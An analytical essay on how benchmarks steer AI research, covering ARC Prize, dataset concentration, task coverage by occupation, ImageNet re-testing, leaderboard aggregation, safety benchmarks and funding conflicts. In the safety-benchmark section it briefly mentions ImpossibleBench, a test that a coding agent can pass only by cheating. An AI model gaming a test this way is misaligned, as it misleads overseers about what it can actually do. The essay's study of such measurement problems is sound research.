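The ARC Prize Foundation has made larger claims for its benchmark than most designers make for theirs. In a review of its 2025 competition, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that ARC-AGI had "pinpointed the arrival" of AI reasoning systems in 2024 and had "catalyzed" several new methods. It also said it believed that whichever team eventually builds AGI was already thinking about ARC.

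There is good evidence that people pay attention to the ARC benchmark. In 2025, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, about the same as in 2024, but the number of papers rose from 47 to 90. OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reported ARC scores in the documents that accompany their models. The prizes for scores and papers that year totaled $137,500, less than half of what one good replica of Slack can cost. The money alone can hardly have influenced the large companies, though it might matter to a student.

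The foundation's claim to have pinpointed the arrival of reasoning systems is fair, since scores on ARC-AGI-1 rose abruptly when they appeared. But detecting these systems is not evidence that ARC helped to produce them. Barber and Denain trace the recent wave of reinforcement learning to o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with answers that a program could check. This suggests that the method came from work on other kinds of task.

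The claim about new methods refers to what the foundation calls refinement loops, in which a system proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and uses the errors to revise it until it fits them all. Jeremy Berman's entry wrote its solutions as instructions in ordinary language. Eric Pang's wrote Python programs and kept a library of useful pieces for later puzzles. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's first-prize paper applied a similar idea inside a network of only 7 million parameters, which improves its answer over up to 16 rounds. The network scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2.

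"Catalyzed" seems justified for entries like these. Their makers designed and tested them on ARC puzzles, submitted them to ARC's competition and published the code as its rules required. Many of them might not exist without the competition. The influence on commercial models is much harder to establish. The foundation describes the long reasoning of models such as Gemini 3 Deep Think as another form of refinement, but that definition would cover nearly any system that checks its work, and ARC can't be credited with all of them. The traces of ARC's colour code in Deep Think's reasoning don't show whether Google changed any research plan because of the benchmark.

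Even so, the small foundation behind ARC got four of the largest AI companies to publish results on a test they did not control, in a format with no commercial use. ARC's prize money and puzzles alone would not explain this. It is stronger evidence than SWE-bench provides that a well-known score can influence companies, because they had little other reason to care about coloured-grid puzzles.

### Who sets the tests

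If benchmarks influence research, the people who make them have some power over what others work on. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied how researchers chose datasets between 2015 and 2020. The study covered 43,140 papers, according to a summary by its lead author (Koch, 2023, *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*). Researchers working on the same kind of task increasingly concentrated on fewer datasets. Across the field, the popular datasets came disproportionately from a few elite institutions.

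The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It would be 0 if researchers used every dataset equally often and would approach 1 if they nearly all used the same one. AIhub's *The life of a dataset in machine learning research* (2022) shows how the coefficient changed over time. Some concentration is useful, because methods tested on different datasets are hard to compare. But it also means that a few institutions choose the problems researchers work on, and that a flaw in one dataset can affect hundreds of papers.

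These data end before the boom in large language models, so the current degree of concentration may be quite different. Companies now face a more direct conflict of interest. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a closed cycle in which those who decide how to evaluate AI also build the systems and profit from their use. OpenAI, for instance, created both SWE-bench Verified and GDPval. A model from its rival Anthropic came first when OpenAI published GDPval, so owning a benchmark does not guarantee a flattering result. But the owner still decides which abilities to measure, and a company is unlikely to pay to test something it has no plans to sell.

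### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, March 2026) maps the results of many such decisions. It compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in total, to the US government's catalogue of 1,016 occupations. The researchers sampled 10,288 of the tasks because many of the larger benchmarks repeat nearly the same task. A language model matched each sampled task to the kinds of work and the skills it involved. Two people checked 90 of the matches, and agreement among them and the model was about 90%.

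The benchmark tasks were overwhelmingly concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Other fields get very little attention, even though people in them do most of their work on computers.

| Field | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

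Skills are similarly uneven. Many of the tasks involve getting information or working with computers, which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment by the study's weighting. Few involve dealing with other people, which nearly every job requires.

Individual benchmarks vary widely in breadth. Wang and colleagues report that SWE-bench covers 13.0% of the types of work (3 of the catalogue's 23 job families), GDPval 47.8% (11), and all 43 benchmarks together 56.5% (13). GDPval, with 220 public tasks, covers almost as many job families as the whole collection.

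The shares are only a rough measure of coverage. Wang and colleagues took about 300 tasks from most of the large benchmarks, so the total for computing depends on how many coding benchmarks they included, and at least eight of the 43 test software engineering. A match also doesn't mean that a task is realistic. Employment is not the only sensible standard either, because, as the study acknowledges, an agent that writes good software can speed up work in other fields. Still, legal work's share is so small, at 0.3%, that it would remain underrepresented after any reasonable correction.

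Wang and colleagues conclude that convenience explains the pattern better than employment or economic value does. Designers prefer tasks that they can describe briefly and a program can grade. Companies choosing training tasks prefer them for the same reason, since reinforcement learning needs a grader. ARC Prize's review similarly names two conditions for reliable automation with 2025 systems: the model already has enough knowledge of the subject, and the task provides feedback that a program can verify.

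Coding may dominate both benchmarks and training because code is easy to check, in which case neither caused the other. That possibility complicates the claim that benchmarks steer research. Wang and colleagues describe benchmarks as a primary driver of agent development, but their data show only which kinds of work benchmarks cover. They could not see the private environments that companies buy, which may already cover more. Barber and Denain found rapid growth in tasks such as filing expense reports, updating customer records and making slides. One founder said that labs look for work that is both valuable and quantifiable. An expense report meets both conditions, but a manager's decision about whom to promote is much harder to grade.

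## Whether benchmark-led research makes real progress

Benchmarks can influence research without making it more productive. A rising score is evidence of real progress only if the systems also get better at things outside the benchmark. Even then, researchers might have achieved more by working on something else. The evidence that benchmarks have led to real gains is fairly good, but there is very little evidence about what research they displaced.

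### Shared tasks and fast copying

Speech recognition shows that a shared test can help a field in trouble. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared the field's ambitions to schemes for turning water into gasoline. According to Koch and Peterson, his criticism helped end most funding for such work until the mid-1980s. Allen Sears, a manager at DARPA, then proposed a competition in which teams would transcribe the same unseen recordings. The most accurate system would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods.

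The first contest, in 1987, had two entrants. A statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based one from Carnegie Mellon University. The following year, with five more teams competing, the statistical approach, which linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering", won decisively. The measure was crude because it counted every word equally, but it settled a dispute that years of argument had left unresolved.

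Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, attributes the speed of recent AI research more to three practices than to deep learning. The practices are sharing data, sharing code that anyone can rerun, and setting challenges with public leaderboards. When the data, code and challenges are all easily available, a researcher can read about a result, reproduce it within minutes, change one thing and publish the new score, and others then copy whatever worked.

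Donoho thinks progress is slower if shared data, shared code or a common challenge is missing. Without a challenge, researchers have no common task to improve on. The Netflix contest for predicting film ratings had data and a leaderboard, but competitors could not build on each other's code. Privacy rules prevent many clinical researchers from sharing their data.

He even suggests that the field would have made striking progress without deep learning. Challenges had already brought large improvements in recognising fingerprints, faces and voices with older methods. He also cites later work showing that a more explainable design that needed far fewer resources could have matched AlexNet's winning margin on ImageNet in 2012. He argues that if someone had entered it, funding might have gone to that design instead.

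His comparison between fields gives his theory some support, but fields that share data easily also tend to have answers that are easy to check, which would speed up research anyway. Recent AI also doesn't fit the theory easily. The companies with the strongest models keep most of their code and training data secret, yet those models have improved very quickly. Money and computing power may substitute for sharing, or these companies may still benefit from decades of open research.

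### ImageNet, tested again

Hardt accepts most of the complaints against benchmarks but still defends them, calling them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians recommend locking test sets away, but machine-learning researchers put theirs online and reused them for years. In theory, overfitting should have made the results worthless.

Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked in 2019 whether it had. To build a new ImageNet test set, they repeated the original procedure as closely as they could:

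1. They searched the photo site Flickr, one of the original sources, for pictures from the same period.
2. Paid online workers looked at batches of pictures and selected those that showed a given category.
3. The researchers chose 10,000 pictures, ten for each category, that workers had selected about as often as the pictures in the old test set.
4. They ran existing models on the new pictures without retraining them.

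On a new ImageNet test set, the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, equivalent to about five years of progress. On a new test set for CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark of tiny pictures, it fell by 3 to 15 points. But the models ranked in nearly the same order as before. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, so the more accurate models lost slightly less. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test set, the newest models should have lost the most.

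The models probably did worse on the new test because its pictures were harder. When Recht and colleagues used only pictures that nearly every worker had selected, the models did slightly better than on the original test. In 2020 Logan Engstrom and colleagues found a statistical bias in how the new set had been matched to the old one. After they corrected for it, only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

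A harder test lowers every score but doesn't necessarily change how the models rank. The models had also learned from the same training images, so differences between them came mostly from their design. Such models tend to make many of the same mistakes, so comparisons between them are more precise than their individual scores.

Hardt describes a more demanding check using ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web data designed to match ImageNet in size but otherwise differ from it as much as possible. Researchers retrained the main model designs of the ImageNet era on ImageNot from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is good evidence that ImageNet helped researchers find better methods, even though its accuracy scores did not carry over to other images.

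Hardt concludes that a benchmark's main scientific product is its ranking. A ranking is enough for a researcher to choose between two designs, but not to support a claim of AGI.

### Why rankings of language models are less secure

*Position* (2025), which argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, points out that rankings are stable only when all the models learned from the same data. Language models don't meet this condition, because companies train them on different and mostly undisclosed text. A ranking may therefore partly reflect how much each model was trained on the test task, and outsiders can rarely equalise that training for the leading models.

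Researchers also evaluate language models on many tests at once and must combine the results. Hardt compares this to an election in which each test's ranking of the models is a vote. Voting theorists have shown that every method of combining such votes has problems. In this invented example, five tests rank three models, and the benchmark orders the models by their average rank.

| Model | Place on tests 1–3 | Place on tests 4–5 | Average place | Average place without C |
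|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | – |

Without model C, model A is ahead of model B. Adding C, the weakest of the three overall, puts B ahead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular benchmarks can change the order at the top in this way. Averaging the raw scores avoids this problem, but then the tests with the widest spread of scores have the most influence.

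Some rankings of language models hold up well when the judge changes. In *K-Bench* (2026), three language-model judges graded 1,602 runs by nine models on scientific requests. Their rankings agreed almost perfectly, at 0.955 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. They disagreed much more about quality. Two judges gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol average marks above 8, the rubric's standard for good work, while the third gave no model more than 7.90. All three judges graded the same runs, so their agreement does not show that the ranking would stay the same on other tasks. They might also share a bias.

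Large gaps in benchmark scores between language models probably reflect real differences in ability, since scores on different tasks are strongly correlated. Small gaps at the top of a leaderboard are much weaker evidence of such differences than they were for ImageNet.

### A museum of everything

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues open *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* with a children's story in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. It has a room for carrots and another for things found on a wall. The last door, labelled "Everything Else", leads outside. Raji and colleagues think a benchmark of general ability has the same problem, because any dataset is finite and reflects somebody's choices.

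Shared tasks began with narrow, practical aims such as transcribing speech, where the benchmark could resemble the job. Researchers later treated ImageNet as a test of general visual understanding, and GLUE, a set of language exercises, as a test of general language understanding. "AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" argues that a theory of these general abilities should have guided the choice of tasks meant to test them. The designers mostly used what was available.

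Raji and colleagues also repeat a complaint by the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff that many researchers had competed to classify irises and mushrooms in two popular datasets, with no apparent effect on botany or mycology.

The ImageNot result is a partial answer. ImageNet covered only part of the visual world, but the designs that did best on it also did best on very different pictures. A benchmark can therefore define an ability badly and still be a good way to choose between methods. Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful, so their argument counts mainly against what people claim from the scores.

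Wagstaff's complaint is harder to dismiss, because a better method for a useless task may help nobody. But it does not apply to every benchmark, since people use speech recognition and machine translation every day. The evidence on coding agents is mixed. METR found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced developers down, but that later ones probably saved them time.

### A field with one method

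Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarks made AI research faster, but they object that the field got this speed by valuing accuracy above almost everything else. In the early years of machine learning, papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, which showed when a method learned well from little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced learning curves, so researchers now get less credit for methods that need little data.

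Koch and Peterson also estimated how many papers appeared each year on various methods between 1993 and 2018. The number on deep learning grew very rapidly from 2013, while the number on alternatives stayed roughly level, so the alternatives' share of the field shrank. Koch and Peterson link this shift to drawbacks such as opaque models, high electricity use and the collection of personal data.

They call it "unanswerable" whether such a "monoculture" is better or worse for knowledge, but suggest that the best argument for it may be that it is bringing general AI closer. That argument has become much stronger since they wrote in 2024. Even without benchmarks, researchers might have crowded into deep learning because it worked.

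The field has also proved less stuck than their interviews suggested. Chollet told them that companies would keep making small improvements with ever larger training runs until they had to explore something new. The reasoning models that later did well on his own puzzles were a new direction, though still within deep learning. They show that a field led by benchmarks can adopt new approaches, at least ones that raise benchmark scores.

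### Half an AGI

Goertzel (2008), an AGI researcher, thought it would be fairly easy to recognise human-level AGI but much harder to measure progress towards it. *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (Goertzel and Wigmore, 2011) attributes this difficulty to what it calls "tricky cognitive synergy". If general intelligence depends on memory, reasoning, perception and other parts that work well only together, a system with most of the parts might perform badly at nearly everything. A narrow program built only to pass an intermediate test could score better. Researchers who followed the scores would then abandon the more promising system.

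McPherson offers a possible reply. If a benchmark contains many kinds of task that developers do not know in advance, they cannot build a narrow program for each, and a numerical score can reveal small improvements. The ARC competitions show how much this reply depends on the tasks being truly varied. The puzzles were hidden, but everyone knew their format, and a system built for that format scored 91.25%.

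Fourati would instead penalise systems with uneven abilities, which makes it harder for a narrow program to get a high overall score. But this does not solve the other half of Goertzel's problem, because an unfinished AGI that fails at everything would still score close to zero.

The way AI has developed is a better reason to doubt the objection. Language models improved gradually across many tasks, without a long period in which the parts existed but did not work together. But recognizing AGI, which was Goertzel's easy case, has been harder than expected. He and many others thought the final achievement would be obvious, yet the announcements of September 2026 did not lead to agreement that AGI had arrived.

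The history of language models cannot fully refute Goertzel, however. If another route to AGI required years of poor scores, a field led by benchmarks would probably not have taken it, and nobody would know that the route worked.

### The research that did not happen

To judge how much harm benchmarks do, we have to compare the research that was done with research that nobody did. Sobhan Lotfi, Ava Iranmanesh and colleagues discuss this problem in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (2026). They borrow the term exaptation from biology, where it means the reuse of a trait for a new function. Some bones of the mammalian ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. Ideas can also become useful for unexpected purposes, but only if somebody preserves them until then.

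Lotfi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks can delay a change of approach, and machine translation is one of their examples. Researchers had proposed neural methods by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until the mid-2010s. A new method had to compete with rivals that had benefited from years of tuning, shared software and experience. Benchmarks eventually confirmed that the neural methods were better. But computers in 1997 were far too slow for the networks that later succeeded, so it is unclear how much of the delay benchmarks caused.

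They acknowledge that their examples also share a weakness: all the neglected ideas eventually succeeded. Ideas that nobody returned to would support their case better. They reply that conservationists face the same difficulty. Nobody knows which extinct species would have proved useful, yet most people accept that losing species is a risk. They add that the range of topics in AI research has stopped growing, though they do not blame benchmarks alone.

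The analogy with extinction is imperfect because anyone can still read an abandoned paper. Neural networks came back after long periods out of fashion, but a few researchers had kept working on them throughout. An idea is much harder to revive once nobody has the relevant skills.

Comparing fields could provide better evidence. Scientific fields have adopted shared challenges at different times, so a researcher could check whether progress sped up more in fields that adopted them than in similar fields that had not yet done so. The researcher would have to measure progress by something other than benchmark scores, such as how widely people used the results or how well old and new methods did on a test created later.

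Progress that follows a benchmark may have other causes. Speech recognition improved after the contests began in 1987, but computers were also getting faster. Protein researchers had held structure-prediction contests for decades before performance jumped when new machine-learning methods arrived. The contests had not been enough to produce the jump, though they made it easy to see.

An experiment would be more convincing. Lotfi and colleagues propose that conferences rank papers in several ways, for instance by novelty as well as by benchmark results, and choose partly at random between papers of nearly equal merit. They want this mainly to protect unusual work, but the random choices would also allow a fair comparison. Ten years later, someone could check whether papers that won the draw had led to more useful research than similar papers that lost. This would measure only the effect of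 acceptance at a conference, so it wouldn't show what AI would look like if benchmarks had never become so important.

### Prizes with conditions

Some organisations use benchmarks to steer research on purpose. ARC Prize wants new ideas to spread, so it pays only for open-source solutions. In 2026 it added prizes partway through the ARC-AGI-3 competition, so that entrants could learn from the leaders before the end. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) describes the first three winners, who shared $37,500:

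- Tufa Labs had a model write and run Python code to investigate each game.
- Reki showed a model pictures of the game and asked for a short plan and up to four moves.
- Md Boktiar Mahbub Murad used a similar method with many optional features, but the version that scored best had the extra features turned off.

The sharing requirement seems to work much as Donoho would expect. The second and third entries both started from the foundation's public template, and Tufa's entry resembled a published harness from Duke University. Tufa published its method early and still won the final competition.

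The winning entries also show the limits of a small prize. All three relied on downloadable models from large companies, either Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. Tufa reported that its gains came from better underlying models and the ability to process images, and that hand-made tools hurt performance. The prize can reward people for publishing new ways to use a model, but it has little influence over how companies make the models.

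### Benchmarks for safety

Funders and researchers also hope that safety benchmarks will direct effort towards making AI safer. This works only if the scores measure something that would not improve anyway as models become more capable. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues tested this in *Safetywashing*. They combined the scores of dozens of models on ordinary benchmarks into a single measure of general capability, then calculated how closely scores on each safety benchmark correlated with it.

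Scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and ETHICS, which tests moral judgements, both had a correlation of about 0.8 with it. A model that knows more will avoid more misconceptions, whether or not it is honest, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. Other tests, including some for social bias, had little correlation with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were more dangerous.

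A benchmark can measure something important even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If larger models give fewer false answers, their users benefit. But the correlation is a reason not to spend a safety budget on raising the score, since companies already have plenty of reasons to make models more capable. ImpossibleBench, in which a coding agent can pass only by cheating, is a better target in this respect because an agent gets no credit for being good at the task itself.

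Lotfi and colleagues have a more basic worry, that the field may settle too early on how to measure safety and alignment. People disagree about what makes a system safe or aligned with human values, even though they can agree on whether a photograph contains a bird. Decades of experience suggest that better scores on capability benchmarks usually go with better systems, but nobody has yet established this for measures such as how often a model refuses harmful requests. Researchers could then get very good at raising scores without making systems safer or better aligned.

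This is a good argument for using several safety measures and checking them against actual incidents. It is a weaker argument for delaying measurement, because companies are releasing models now and have to decide whether those models are safe enough.

### A profession of test-makers

*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) argues that the people who build language models should not also be the main people who design the tests. Early scientists such as Galileo made their own instruments, but specialists took over as the instruments became more complicated. The paper proposes a similar profession for AI, called model metrology after the science of measurement. Academics gain most from a benchmark that many people cite, and companies gain most from one that makes their latest product look good. A careful test for a single use takes more work and brings less attention.

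One proposal uses a case involving Air Canada to illustrate what metrologists might do. The airline's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline did not offer, and the airline had to pay. Nobody could have foreseen this from a high score on a general benchmark. Under the proposal, the airline would write down its rules, and another language model would play difficult customers, such as a prankster or an angry stranded traveller. A program would then check the chatbot's replies against the rules. Using new conversations each time would make the answers hard to memorise.

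Deciding whether a vague reply amounts to a promise may still require a human or model judge. Tests that keep changing also have problems. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds on benchmarks that alternate between training a model and collecting examples it gets wrong. Saxon and colleagues propose something different, but the result is a reason not to assume that new items alone will keep a test useful.

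The bigger limitation for AGI is that Saxon and colleagues want people to stop relying on general measures when deciding whether to use a system. That would help an airline, but tests for particular businesses, however many, would not show whether a system's abilities are as broad as a person's. Saxon and colleagues' case for independent specialists still applies to AGI tests, and organisations such as METR and ARC Prize already do some of this work.

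### Who chooses, and who pays

Governments chose many of the early tests. DARPA decided which problems mattered, how to divide them into tasks and who could compete. Companies have since become much more powerful. Koch and Peterson report that the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Ken Church, who used to direct language research at the Chinese company Baidu, told them that the US standards institute "no longer matters".

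Company involvement does not make a test bad. Companies can afford expert graders, and they often know best where their models fail. Google DeepMind invited outsiders to write tests for the framework by Burnell and colleagues. But DeepMind had already chosen which faculties to test, so the outsiders worked within its definition of the problem.

Funding can also create doubts about a test run by someone else. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath and had access to many of its problems and solutions. Epoch AI did not disclose this until December 2024, and later acknowledged that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on them and that a separate set would remain hidden from the company. Readers could not judge the risk to OpenAI's scores until they knew about the arrangement, although nothing in it shows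 that the scores were false.

Independent funding would reduce such conflicts, especially for tests that no company has a commercial reason to buy. Public agencies are an obvious source, but they have their own priorities, as DARPA's military interests showed. Lotfi and colleagues also see a danger in governments writing benchmarks into regulations. A flawed legal standard is much harder to revise than a research test, which researchers can drop within months.
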